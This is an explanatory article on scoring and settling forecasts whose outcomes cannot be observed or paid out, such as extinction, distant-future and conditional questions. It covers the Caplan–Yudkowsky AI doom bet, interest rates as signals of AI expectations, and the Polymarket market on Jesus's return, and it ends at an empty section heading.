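# Forecasts whose outcomes can never be observed or paid out

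## How forecasts are settled, and three ways settlement fails

A forecast of an uncertain event is usually given as a probability, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 20% chance that a government will fall within the year. Weather services, companies, intelligence agencies and public websites collect these forecasts, and many reward forecasters with money, points or a place on a leaderboard. They can do this only after the event has happened or failed to happen. Someone then declares the outcome, a step forecasters call *resolution*, and the reward depends on how close each probability was to that outcome.

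Some important questions cannot be settled this way. If humans go extinct, nobody will be left to collect on a correct forecast of it. A forecast about the year 2150 pays out after the forecaster has died. A city that asks how a new bridge would affect traffic, then decides not to build it, never learns the answer. Economists, computer scientists and forecasting researchers have proposed rewarding accuracy on such questions by paying early, settling on a stand-in for the outcome, making some decisions at random, or scoring forecasters against one another. Judging whether these schemes reward accuracy or only something that resembles it requires knowing why ordinary settlement works and where it fails.

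### Contracts, scores and market scores

The simplest instrument is a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. A trader who gives the event probability p expects p dollars from the contract, and so expects to gain by buying below that price or selling above it. That is why people read a price of 20 cents as a 20% chance. But according to an objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, the fair price of a bet on E reflects the bettor's probability that E happens *and* that the prize arrives. This makes little difference for a horse race, but if no one can verify the event, the fair price may fall to zero however likely the event is.

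A contract also needs somebody to take the other side, but a scoring rule can reward a single forecaster, using a formula based on her reported probability and the outcome. The obvious formula, which pays her the probability she gave to the actual outcome, rewards exaggeration. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, considers a forecaster who believes that tomorrow will be sunny with probability 70%, cloudy with 20% and rainy with 10%. Her expected payment is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54 if she reports honestly, but 0.70 if she claims to be certain of sun.

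A *proper scoring rule* is a formula under which a forecaster expects to do best by reporting their true probability. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play. His penalty is the squared distance between the report q and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who believes p expects a penalty of

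p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster cannot change the last term, and the squared term is zero only when q = p. If the forecaster believes the probability is 0.2, the expected loss is 0.16 for an honest report, 0.20 for a report of zero and 0.25 for a report of 0.5.

The other common choice, the logarithmic score, goes back to Good in 1952. Its reward is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The expected reward is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), whose slope, p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero only at q = p. The logarithmic score penalizes misplaced certainty much more harshly than Brier's rule does. A forecaster who reports zero for an event that then happens loses 1 under Brier's rule and an infinite amount under the logarithmic score. Waghmare and Ziegel report that, of the two best-known public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open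 uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

Scores of this kind leave the organiser with a separate forecast from each forecaster. The economist Robin Hanson combined such scores with markets, first in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003) and then at more length in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007). His *market scoring rule* has one public forecast, which anyone may replace. Whoever replaces it receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the old one.

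Suppose a patron opens a question at 50% and pays each trader $100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new to the old probability of the actual outcome. Ada raises the forecast to 70%, Ben lowers it to 60%, and trading stops. If the event happens, Ada receives 100 × ln(0.7/0.5), or $33.65, and Ben owes $15.42. If it does not, Ada owes $51.08 and Ben receives $28.77. The intermediate forecasts cancel, so the patron's total payment depends only on the first and last ones. The patron pays $18.23 if the event happens, and could never pay more than 100 × ln 2, about $69, however many people traded. Each change of forecast is equivalent to buying or selling $1 contracts at a moving price, so a result about scores also applies to prices.

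Honest reporting maximises the expected payment. According to Hanson, people maximise that payment provided they are risk-neutral and have what he calls event-independent utility, meaning that a dollar is worth the same to them whichever way the question comes out.

A little algebra shows how much hangs on that condition. Let the reward count with weight a if the event happens and weight b if it does not, whether because of death, delay or the small print of a website. The forecaster now minimises ap(1 − q)² + b(1 − p)q², and the best report becomes

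q = ap / (ap + b(1 − p)).

The logarithmic score gives the same result. The best report is p if a and b are equal, however small they are, and differs from p otherwise.

### Extinction

A forecaster who can collect only if people survive has a = 0. The expected Brier reward on an extinction question is then −(1 − p)q², which is highest at q = 0 for every p below 1. At a credence of 0.2, the honest report earns −0.8 × 0.04 = −0.032 in expectation, while a report of zero earns 0. At a credence of 0.99, the honest report earns about −0.0098, so zero is still better. Since optimists and pessimists have the same best report, an onlooker learns nothing from it. A fixed bonus for taking part would not change this, because the forecaster would also receive it only if the event did not happen.

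The problem is worse for contracts, because a share that pays $1 after human extinction is worth nothing to its holder, who will be dead. A "No" share pays $1 in every outcome where its owner is alive to collect. Someone who sells "Yes" at 20 cents keeps the money if humanity survives and never has to pay out if it doesn't. Traders therefore have a reason to sell whatever they believe about the risk, and the price falls towards zero. It may stop slightly above zero, because sellers must lock up money for a return that shrinks as the price drops. A LessWrong essay, *prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with*, suggests that this is a large part of why Polymarket and Kalshi, two of the biggest prediction exchanges, list no question on human extinction. If they did list one, a price of one cent would not be evidence that traders thought extinction unlikely.

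Hanson's market scoring rule does not solve this problem. In the $100 market above, a trader who moves an extinction forecast from 20% down to 5% receives 100 × ln(0.95/0.80), or $17.19, whenever payment is possible. A trader who believes the 20% forecast and moves it back loses the same amount. People may still report honestly out of pride or principle, and many probably do on a site that awards only points, but doing so lowers their score.

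*futarchy xrisks and near misses*, a post on using markets to guide policy about existential risks, argues that many of these disasters would be survivable or slow, and that markets would be likely, though not certain, to collapse afterwards. Winners would then have a small chance of collecting rather than none, but this does not help much. If that chance is one in ten, a forecaster whose credence is 0.2 does best to report 0.02/(0.02 + 0.8), or about 2.4%. To work backwards to the 20%, readers would need to know the one-in-ten figure and know that every trader shared it. The post sees the main problem as how irrational people are about such risks and how little discipline a market can bring to them.

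In the blog post *Refuge Markets*, Hanson suggests trading something that keeps its value until close to the end. He imagines a shelter, perhaps in a mine, stocked with years of food and staffed in shifts, and tickets that entitle the holder to a place there on a given date. Some tickets would be valid only if, for example, the United States and Russia had just broken off diplomatic relations. A ticket to an ordinary resort, valid on the same condition, would rise in price with the chance of the diplomatic break. The refuge ticket would rise with that chance and also with the chance that a disaster follows in which the shelter saves lives, so comparing the two prices would give information about the disaster. Hanson concedes that ticket sales would not cover the shelter's cost. One reader objected that in such a crisis the people in power would confiscate the tickets. Traders who expected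 this would doubt the value of a ticket, just as they would doubt the value of a dollar payout.

### Every related price shifts too

Traders who can spend money only if they survive will misprice more than the extinction question. Consider any event E, and a trader for whom extinction cancels the bet. At a price c the trader gains 1 − c if E happens and people survive, and loses c if E does not happen and people survive. The two balance at

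c = P(E and survival) / P(survival),

which is the probability of E *given* survival. The LessWrong essay illustrates this with a die. A contract pays $1 on a roll of 4, 5 or 6, but a roll of 1 makes the bettor indifferent to money. Three of the five faces that still matter are winners, so the contract is worth 60 cents to this bettor, although the true chance is 50%. If E is extinction itself, the formula gives zero, and the worthless share of the previous section turns out to be a special case.

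Traders who price contracts conditional on survival overprice events associated with safety and underprice events associated with danger. Suppose a great-power nuclear war has a 10% chance of happening, half of such wars would kill everyone, and there is no other threat. These traders will value a contract that pays $1 if war happens at 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3 cents. An official who read that price as a probability would underestimate the risk of war by about half.

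The effect is small when the numbers are less dramatic. The essay's author uses the example of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which he expects would delay dangerous AI by cutting off the chip supply. He puts the year's extinction risk at 3% overall and 0.2% if China invades. These estimates raise the fair price of an invasion contract from 9 cents to about 9.3 cents, a result he calls lame. The uncertainty about such estimates is far larger than the correction.

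Timing also matters. A market on whether a president will press a button that launches every missile three weeks later settles while everyone is still alive, so the losers feel their losses. Even when death comes before settlement, it does not entirely cancel a bet, because the trader has gone without the stake in the meantime. The essay's remedy is to bet with borrowed money that falls due later. A reader from Australia expects his government to survive a nuclear war better than most, but he cannot act on that expectation because exchanges pay out in US dollars. Traders condition on a world where the payout still buys something, and survival is only the most obvious requirement.

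### Long waits

Distance in time does a different kind of damage. If the answer arrives in 2150 whichever way it goes, the delay shrinks a and b by the same factor, and the honest report remains the best one. What shrinks is the reason to bother. Suppose the stake is $1,000 times the Brier score. A forecaster who believes 0.2 and carelessly reports 0.5 gives up an expected $90. If money at that date is worth a hundredth of money now, the carelessness costs 90 cents, and no one will spend an afternoon of research to save 90 cents. (Contracts have a further trouble, since a buyer must put money down today and forgo what it would earn elsewhere, and that moves the price itself.)

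When "yes" and "no" would be settled at different times, a forecaster who cares less about later scores no longer does best by reporting honestly. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, give a clear example from the forecasting site CSET-Foretell, which asked whether the US government would bring an antitrust suit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025. A suit would settle the question at once, while a "no" would probably have to wait until the deadline. One of the site's top forecasters wrote, "If this question resolves positively I will get a lot of points," and added that in five years he would probably no longer care about his score. If a forecaster believes the probability is 30% and gives the score from a "no" a tenth of the weight of the score from a "yes", the best report is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.07), or 81%.

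Sempere and Lawsen showed that Good Judgment Open's scoring formula had the same distortion. The site multiplied each Brier score by the fraction of the question's duration for which the forecaster had an active forecast, counting only the time up to resolution. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and the question otherwise closes with "no" after a year. The first two weeks get full weight if the event happens but only 2/52 if it doesn't, so a forecaster who believes the chance is 10% gets the best expected score for that period by reporting 74%. The company told them that it already knew of the flaw and that the private platform for its best forecasters used a proper scoring rule.

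### Branches not taken

A forecast can also go unsettled because it depends on a decision that nobody takes. In a *conditional market*, people trade on an outcome given some condition, such as a city's average commute if it builds a bridge. Hanson describes a bet on A given B as a swap, in which the trader acquires "$1 if A and B" and hands over "$1 if B and not A". If B doesn't happen, neither side owes anything, which has the same effect as a refund.

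Let r be the chance that the city builds the bridge. This multiplies every expected reward on the bridge question by r, so a and b both equal r. As long as r is above zero and the forecasts do not affect it, honest reports still earn the most on average, but by a smaller margin. With the same $1,000 stake and a 5% chance of construction, the mistake that cost $90 now costs $4.50 on average. If r is 0, every report earns nothing. A council that has already ruled out the bridge can still ask for forecasts about it, but forecasters will have no financial reason to think about their answers.

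The problem is worse if the council reads the prices before it chooses, because traders can then influence r, and the prices may misdirect the decision. Economists call a set of such markets, one for each available action, a *decision market*. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, point out that these markets still depend on some eventual outcome and require the decision-maker to give every action, even those that look bad, a real chance of being chosen.

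### Unseen, unpayable or only expensive

Srinivasan and colleagues group together all questions whose true answer is unavailable or too costly to obtain. Their examples are the causal effects of policies, politics in the distant future, and whether a social media post counts as misinformation. The grouping makes sense for their purposes, but these questions pose different problems for settlement.

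Nobody can observe the traffic on an unbuilt bridge, however much money or time they have. If a large enough asteroid were on its way, everyone might know the answer to the extinction question for days, but no payment would be worth having. The question about 2150 poses a smaller problem, because somebody will see the answer and could pay the forecaster's heirs. A panel of specialists could examine the social media post next week if someone paid them.

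If expense is the only obstacle, the organiser can check one question in ten, chosen at random after the forecasts are in, and multiply the rewards on it by ten. A risk-neutral forecaster then expects the same reward as under full checking, so an honest report is still the best one. No fix this simple works for the bridge, because the city would have to build it to check that question.

An organiser might instead trust people who have forecast similar questions well. That is reasonable for bridges, since cities have built many, but there is no such record for extinction. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods*, a chapter on putting numbers to existential risk, quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that apocalyptic predictions are not open to experimental verification, "at least not more than once". For extinction, the payment can still come before the outcome, with a debt that falls due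 only if the world is still there.

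## The Caplan–Yudkowsky bet: collecting before the end of the world

The economist Bryan Caplan and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky have a bet on whether the world will end before 2030. Yudkowsky fears that artificial intelligence will soon destroy humanity, and Caplan finds this fear fanciful. Yudkowsky could not collect his winnings after extinction, so Caplan paid him $100 up front, in January 2017. If the world still exists at the start of 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation.

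### The terms

Yudkowsky wrote the conditions and Caplan published them on his blog. Caplan loses only if "nonaligned AI", roughly an AI outside human control, has ended the world by midnight GMT on 1 January 2030. The world has not ended if biological humans are still running around on its surface. Caplan wins if someone deliberately uses an AI under their own control to end the world, but not if somebody builds one and turns it loose. If everyone still seems to be here, the world counts as intact, and neither man may argue that it is a simulation or that an AI is deceiving them.

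The debt rises with the consumer price index. If the government retires the index or it becomes unreliable, the two men will agree on another or ask a third party. The aim is for Caplan to get back twice what he paid in real terms. Caplan's heirs can collect if he dies, and Yudkowsky's main heir takes on the debt if the inheritance from him exceeds $200.

Caplan said he would happily have taken the same odds on the end of the world from any cause, because he could not collect in any of those cases. The bet's careful wording about AI therefore matters less than it seems to. What each man gains or loses depends on whether the debt can be paid in 2030, and disasters other than AI could prevent that. If an asteroid killed everyone in 2028, Caplan would win the bet, but nobody would be left to pay him or to be paid. If a war left a few thousand survivors, he would win and almost certainly still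 get nothing.

### The break-even credence

Let p be the borrower's credence that the world ends before the debt falls due. For each dollar he receives now he must repay R dollars, in real terms, if the world survives. Let d be the value to him today of a real dollar on the repayment date. His expected gain per dollar is

1 − (1 − p)dR,

which is positive if

p > 1 − 1/(dR).

The lender's expected gain is the same expression with the sign reversed and his own values for p and d, so he should accept if his credence is below his own threshold. In this bet, R is 2 and the wait is 13 years. The discount factor d depends on the real interest rate, which is the interest rate adjusted for inflation.

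| Real interest rate | Value today of $1 in 13 years | Credence at which the bet breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2% | $0.77 | 0.35 |
| 5% | $0.53 | 0.06 |
| 5.5% | $0.50 | 0 |

Someone who can borrow at 2% should take Yudkowsky's side only if he thinks the world has at least a 35% chance of ending. Someone who can otherwise borrow only at more than 5.5% should take it even if he thinks the world is perfectly safe, because the bet is the cheapest loan he can get. Caplan wrote that he saw the bet primarily as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, since at that rate he could double his money without betting. He thought rates that high were highly unlikely, but still far more likely than doomsday.

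Two people can also make this bet when they agree on the chance of doom, so the bet alone doesn't prove that their beliefs differ. Suppose both put the chance at 10%, the lender can earn only 1% on his savings, and the borrower would pay 6% to borrow elsewhere. The promise of $200 is then worth about $158 to the lender and costs the borrower about $84, so both gain by trading it for $100.

This problem gets worse as the risk gets smaller. A borrower who can get money at 2% and who puts the chance of doom within 13 years at 5% should agree to repay up to 1.36 times what he receives, compared with 1.29 times on an ordinary loan. The annual interest rates are 2.4% and 2.0%, and a difference that small could easily come from a bank's willingness to lend or the borrower's credit history.

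If the repayment is a large enough multiple of the loan, the break-even probability stays low even after interest. One reader of Caplan's post said that he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, in return for an inflation-adjusted $1,000 if someone creates a nonaligned superintelligence and the world survives it. At zero interest, Yudkowsky breaks even if he gives that combination a 1% chance. At 5% interest over 20 years, the break-even chance rises only to about 2.7%. But only a borrower who is nearly certain that such an AI either won't arrive or won't leave survivors would accept these terms.

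### Default, memory and a bettor who wants to lose

The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the bet differed from any other loan, since he wouldn't have to repay his mortgage either if the world ended. He answered that two prominent intellectuals were going on record in a way that people would notice, and that without this publicity the bet was just a loan. That seems right, so most of the bet's value as evidence lies in the publicity. Another reader complained that the sums were trivial relative to the bettors' incomes and so did little to show that either was sincere.

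Ted Sanders, another commenter, thought the most relevant question was whether both parties or their estates would remember the bet in 2030 and bother to settle it. If the lender expects repayment with probability q when the world survives, his threshold falls to 1 − 1/(qdR). At 2% interest and a q of 0.8, Caplan should lend only if he puts the chance of doom below 19%. If q is below about 0.65, he expects to lose money even if doom is impossible. Someone who expects the world to end also has less reason to keep his finances in order for 2030, and a reader named Sam commented that Yudkowsky's credit risk was probably connected to his devotion to the thesis.

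Lenders usually ask for collateral to limit credit risk, but collateral would defeat the purpose of this bet. If Yudkowsky had to leave $200 with a third party until 2030, he would have less to spend before the predicted end of the world than if he had never bet. Payment in advance therefore works only between people who trust each other, which is tolerable for a $100 bet but a serious obstacle to a market among strangers.

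A reader objected that Yudkowsky clearly wanted to lose the bet, which made his beliefs hard to infer from it. Yudkowsky more or less agreed. He explained in the comments that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one against the program AlphaGo beating the Go champion Lee Sedol and one against Donald Trump winning the presidency, while Caplan had won all of his. He had therefore asked to bet Caplan that the world would end, to exploit Caplan's ability to win bets. The terms required Caplan to state this purpose when he announced the bet. Yudkowsky warned that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance" on his part, but he allowed that people might draw conclusions from his feeling that survival to 2030 was the most he could reasonably ask for.

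The break-even formula assumes that both sides bet to make money, and Yudkowsky said he did not. Caplan's acceptance is easier to interpret, but it is not very informative either. If he could otherwise earn 2%, it shows only that he put the chance of doom below 35%, as would most people who have never thought about the matter.

### Refuge tickets

Robin Hanson's refuge tickets also let people trade before a disaster, but without a loan. A place in a shelter becomes more valuable as danger approaches, so a trader who foresees the danger early can buy a ticket and later sell it at a profit to someone who sees it late. The trader makes that profit before the disaster, so it doesn't depend on the trader or the dollar surviving.

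Hanson's first sketch left open how to turn ticket prices into an indicator of disaster. In a later post, *Compare Refuge, Resort*, he imagined a cheap hotel near an airport with a shelter dug underneath it. He estimated that a shelter for 36 people, with four years of air, water, food and power, would cost $2 million, or less than $14,000 per person per year. A subsidized market maker would trade hotel tickets for shelter tickets for the same dates, and the indicator would be the number of hotel tickets needed to buy one shelter ticket. Changes in interest rates, wealth or the local economy should affect both tickets alike and so mostly cancel out, a correction that the Caplan–Yudkowsky bet lacked.

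Suppose a week in the hotel is worth $500, traders see a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster that week, and a place in the shelter during that disaster would be worth $10 million to them. The shelter ticket should sell for $600, or 1.2 hotel tickets. The extra $100 is the chance of disaster multiplied by the value of the place, and nobody can work out either factor from prices alone. Hanson was more interested in comparisons. If a shelter ticket trades for 1.1 hotel tickets when both are valid only if a government starts a geo-engineering programme, and for 1.2 when both are valid only if it doesn't, traders think the programme halves the risk, provided that a place is worth the same either way.

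This also answers part of the worry that nobody would honour the tickets. Suppose traders expect the guards to turn away half the ticket holders, whether or not the programme starts. The extra price of a shelter ticket falls from $50 to $25 with the programme and from $100 to $50 without it, so the programme still appears to halve the risk. Hanson argued that the policy advice goes wrong only if the chance of dishonour differs substantially between policies, and he asked which policies could plausibly have that effect. To deal with ticket holders who don't turn up, he proposed selling several tickets for each place, ranked by priority.

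Hanson's own earlier paper, *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007), gives reasons to doubt the rest of the scheme. He describes how cooperation breaks down when people stop expecting a future in which others will remember how they behaved. A judge who would normally refuse a bribe may take one when his life is at stake, and people may stop trusting bank accounts and even paper money. Hanson also thought that a refuge might have to be isolated, well defended or secret to keep desperate people from looting it, but a refuge under a hotel by an airport, with publicly traded tickets, can hardly be secret.

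Fox, in *Bets on an Extreme Future*, adds that the tickets are relevant only to disasters in which a shelter helps and people have time to reach it. A disaster that also kills the people underground adds nothing to the price of a ticket, so the scheme fails for complete extinction just as an ordinary contract does. It can measure the risk of disasters that some people would survive. Even for these, *futarchy xrisks and near misses* points out that people who overestimate the danger lose money steadily, while people who underestimate it lose nothing until the disaster comes.

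### Interest rates and the whole economy's bet

Doubling a sum in 13 years takes annual growth of 5.5%. A person who can borrow at 2% breaks even on the Caplan–Yudkowsky bet if he puts the chance of doom at about 3.3% a year, because the two rates together come to roughly 5.5%. The same calculation applies to any long loan. One commenter on Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, observed that lending money until after a supposed doomsday is equivalent to betting that the world will survive it. Yudkowsky once had a similar idea, the "Apocalypse Bet", but according to Fox he gave it up. Hanson had objected that the factors behind an interest rate are hard to separate.

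Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish nevertheless applied this reasoning to government bonds in January 2023. They start from a standard equation of macroeconomics, the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg.

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the expected growth rate, ρ measures how much people discount the future, including for the chance that they will be dead, and σ measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption over time. People who expect to die soon, or to be far richer soon, have little reason to save, so lenders become scarce and the rate rises.

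As an extreme case, they consider someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year and otherwise expects the same income as now. At zero interest he should borrow, because he expects to repay only $5 of every $10. He stops wanting to borrow only when the rate reaches 100%. This is the break-even formula with R equal to 2 and no discounting.

For a more realistic case, they assumed that the yearly chance of transformative AI, meaning AI as consequential as the industrial revolution, starts at 2% and rises to 4% by the late 2030s. They also assumed that such an AI has a 15% chance of causing extinction and otherwise raises growth to 30% a year. Their model then gives a 30-year real interest rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if no such AI is coming. The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. A 50% chance of transformative AI within five years would have added 13 percentage points.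 They concluded that investors were decisively rejecting the idea that transformative AI would arrive in under ten years.

They then varied the chance that the AI causes extinction from 0% to 100%, and the rate moved only from 5.8% to 6.3%. A very high rate would therefore suggest that investors expected enormous change, but would give almost no indication of whether they expected extinction or great wealth. A low rate is easier to interpret, because if the theory is right, investors expect neither.

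The evidence for the theory is much better on growth than on extinction. The academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), uses inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada to show that higher real rates went with faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. It finds a similar link in 89 countries using professional forecasts of inflation. It found essentially no direct evidence on extinction, so it relies on studies of individuals. When a new AIDS therapy raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education, and people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings support the claim that people who expect to die young invest less, but they do not show that bond markets respond to a threat to everybody.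 Disasters that people survive are generally thought to lower rates, because frightened people save more.

Some readers doubted that bond prices reflected any view about transformative AI. One argued that most bond traders had no estimate of its probability, and that the few who did controlled too little money to move the price. Others replied that the arguments were public and the rewards for acting on them huge. But the size of the reward depends on the kind of trade. A trader who bets against long-term bonds profits only if other investors change their minds while there is still time, and Chow and colleagues concede that a sudden catastrophe would prevent this. A borrower avoids this problem by getting the money at once, as Yudkowsky did. But banks limit how much anyone can borrow, and a few worried borrowers won't shift the price of American government debt.

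Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, disputed the theory itself. In a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), he models an economy in which AI automates most human work and growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero. If he is right, investors could expect an AI boom while rates are low, so even a low rate would not clearly show what they expect.

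### What rates have done since

Many estimates of America's long-run real interest rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Chow and colleagues would expect a rise if investors were starting to take AI into account. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) tested this explanation by examining how markets reacted to news. They found that the rise is not explained by news about AI, government debt or monetary policy.

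Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) found that bond yields moved in the opposite direction. The July 2026 version examines 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. Yields on American government bonds fell around these dates, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. The fall was concentrated in the 17 releases around which Metaculus forecasters brought forward their date for general AI. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), however, found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight ones, which anyone can download.

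The simplest reading is that good news about AI made investors expect slower growth or worry less about an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release would have had to lower the yearly chance of such an outcome by about 0.1 percentage points, or nearly 3 points over all 30 releases. They admit that this is surprisingly large and consider other explanations, including Maresca's, in which wealth moves away from the people who buy safe bonds. They also consider a version in which AI makes rich households richer and they save most of the gain.

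They also tested whether beliefs about extinction alone could explain the fall in yields. An ordinary government bond and an inflation-protected one that mature on the same date are both worthless if nobody is alive to be paid. If only the chance of extinction changed, both prices should move in the same proportion, leaving their ratio unchanged. But the ratio rose for long maturities, with marginal statistical significance from nine years upwards, so something else must have changed. The test cannot show how much of the fall in yields, if any, came from beliefs about extinction, because those beliefs cancel out of the ratio. It also cannot distinguish extinction from unlimited plenty, which would make money worthless too.

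## The market on the return of Jesus: what a long wait does to a price

Interest rates also distort the prices of bets unrelated to growth or extinction, and the distortion is easiest to see when almost nobody doubts the answer. In March 2025 Polymarket opened a market on whether Jesus Christ would return that year. "Yes" shares rose as high as 5 cents in the first three days and then traded steadily at 3 cents. Read as a probability, that price would mean traders saw a 3% chance of his return that year.

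### Prices and volume

By mid-July, according to BitPinas' *Will Jesus Christ Return in 2025?* (2025), the price had fallen to 2 cents and trading had reached about $763,000. Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ's Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026) put total trading for the year at $3.3 million, most of it on "No". The market settled as "No" on 1 January 2026. The 5.5% in Bloomberg's headline was the annualized return for people who bought "No" in April, which implies that they paid a little over 96 cents a share. Gizmodo's *Checking in on Polymarket* (2026) notes that this beat the return on short-term US Treasury bills.

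Polymarket then opened the same question for 2026. "Yes" cost about 2 cents in early January, according to International Business Times UK's *Jesus Christ's Second Coming*, and rose to 4.7 cents in February. It was at 2.1 cents on 12 June, according to CryptoSlate's *Will Jesus Christ return before 2027?* (2026), and 0.9 cents in late November, according to Blaze Media's *No one knows the day or hour of Jesus' return* (2026). The last column below converts each price into the yearly return, before fees, for someone who bought "No" on that date and held it until the end of the year.

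| Date in 2026 | Price of "Yes" | Yearly return on "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Early January | 2 cents | 2% |
| 10 February | 4.7 cents | 5.6% |
| 12 June | 2.1 cents | 3.9% |
| 22 November | 0.9 cents | 8.8% |

For comparison, Parry (2026), in *Why is "Will Jesus Christ return" a Polymarket bet?*, puts the yield on a Treasury bill at about 4%. Only the June price fits that rate almost exactly. The November return is less than a cent a share, though, so few people would bother to collect it.

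Trading volume is weak evidence of interest in the question, because it counts a share again each time it changes hands. Volume had reached $45 million by mid-March, according to Fortune's *Betting on 5 minute swings on bitcoin price are the hot new thing on prediction markets* (2026), and Parry gives more than $70 million by December. On 12 June, when CryptoSlate showed a volume of $63.7 million, only $1.83 million was staked on the question. *Polymarket Traders Vote on Jesus' Return* (Capozzalo and Squiffs, 2026) also reports that volume surged after a user mistakenly put $70,000 into rewards for people who traded in this market.

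### Who sells and who buys

Sceptics do not push the price of "Yes" down to zero because they would have to tie up a lot of money for a small return. According to Protos' *Why Polymarket users are betting that Jesus Christ will return*, when "Yes" costs 2.9 cents, a trader who wants to win $29,000 has to stake $971,000 until the end of the year. If the money could earn 4% elsewhere, a dollar certain to be paid in a year is worth 96.2 cents today. Even a trader who is certain that the answer is "No" will therefore stop buying "No" once "Yes" falls to 3.8 cents.

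Polymarket issues "Yes" and "No" shares in pairs, at $1 for the pair, so every "No" share has a matching "Yes" share that somebody has chosen to own. In *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year*, Neyman (2025) doubts three possible motives for owning "Yes" shares. He thinks that hardly anyone who trades on Polymarket sincerely expects the Second Coming this year, and that several hundred dollars is a lot to spend on a joke. He also argues that Polymarket would step in if the token holders who vote on its disputed outcomes declared that Jesus had returned.

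His readers were less sure. One pointed to a multi-million-dollar market on a minerals deal with Ukraine that had settled as "Yes" although no deal had happened. Even a small risk of a wrong settlement helps keep the price of "Yes" up, because it gives some traders a reason to buy "Yes" and makes others want a larger discount on "No".

Neyman prefers a theory from his friend Jesse Richardson, a Polymarket trader, that people buy "Yes" because they expect the owners of "No" to need cash later in the year. A reply under Neyman's post gives the example of a trader who has paid 97 cents for a "No" share. In November, shares in Zohran Mamdani winning the New York mayoral election are selling for 70 cents, and she thinks he has an 85% chance. If she sells her "No" share for 95 cents and puts the money on Mamdani, she expects to get back about $1.15, which is better than waiting for a dollar. Her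 sale lets somebody who bought "Yes" at 3 cents sell at 5.

Something similar happened in the 2024 American election. A week before the vote, shares in a Kamala Harris victory in Kentucky, a safe Republican state, cost about 0.3 cents. On election day they cost about 1.5 cents, because traders who had bet against her there wanted their money for other bets. Harris's chances in Kentucky had not improved, but anyone who had bought early could sell for five times what they had paid.

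The theory explains why a sensible person might buy "Yes", but it does not make "Yes" a good purchase. One reader objected that the price of "Yes" has to fall over time unless cash on the platform becomes steadily scarcer, because if "No" still cost 97 cents in December, it would earn an annualized 44% over the last month. The largest owner of "Yes" in the 2026 market had lost about $58,000 by late November, according to Blaze Media. Neyman also expected higher prices in election years. "Yes" was generally no more expensive in 2026, which had congressional elections, than in 2025, but a single year is weak evidence either way.

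Another motive for bidding on "Yes" is the reward Polymarket pays to traders who keep offers open. When a price is below 10 cents, it pays only those who offer both to buy and to sell. One of Neyman's readers noted that this rewards people for bidding on "Yes" even if they think it cannot win. A well-known trader who said he knew the largest owners of "Yes" described them as very smart, and thought their reasons included both these rewards and the expected shortage of cash.

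### A bet on the price itself

The jump in February 2026 had a more specific cause. Polymarket had opened a second market, on whether "Yes" in the first one would cost more than 5 cents on 17 February. A copy of the rules on the data site Struct shows that the price had to be above that level for most of the minutes between midnight and 1 a.m. in New York. Edelstein (2026), in *When Derivatives Distort The Odds On Polymarket, Fake News Follows*, reports that "Yes" had been trading at around 2.5 cents, and that it climbed to 4.7 cents on 10 February as people tried to make the second bet pay. It got no higher, and the second market settled at zero after more than $665,000 of trading. (Struct gives $826,000.)

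The second bet gives its holders an incentive to buy "Yes" shares in the first market. Gizmodo put the chance of the second bet paying at about 25%. At 25 cents a share, 100,000 shares cost $25,000 and pay $100,000 if they win, so their owner could lose up to $75,000 on "Yes" shares in the first market and still break even. At 5 cents each, $75,000 buys 1.5 million shares, and sceptics would have to put up $1.4 million to match it. Holding a price that close to zero takes about twenty times as much money as pushing it up. The whole market held only $1.83 million in June.

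Edelstein quotes the economist Rajiv Sethi, who wrote that the traders knew the true chance was zero and were "trying to out-think each other". Polymarket nevertheless advertised the rise in the odds on social media. Sethi had described a more serious case in September 2024, when traders could bet on whether Harris or Trump would have the higher price in the main market over a three-hour period. Traders bet heavily on Harris in the main market to lift her into the lead, and one of them staked about $2.5 million.

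### A wait of 74 years

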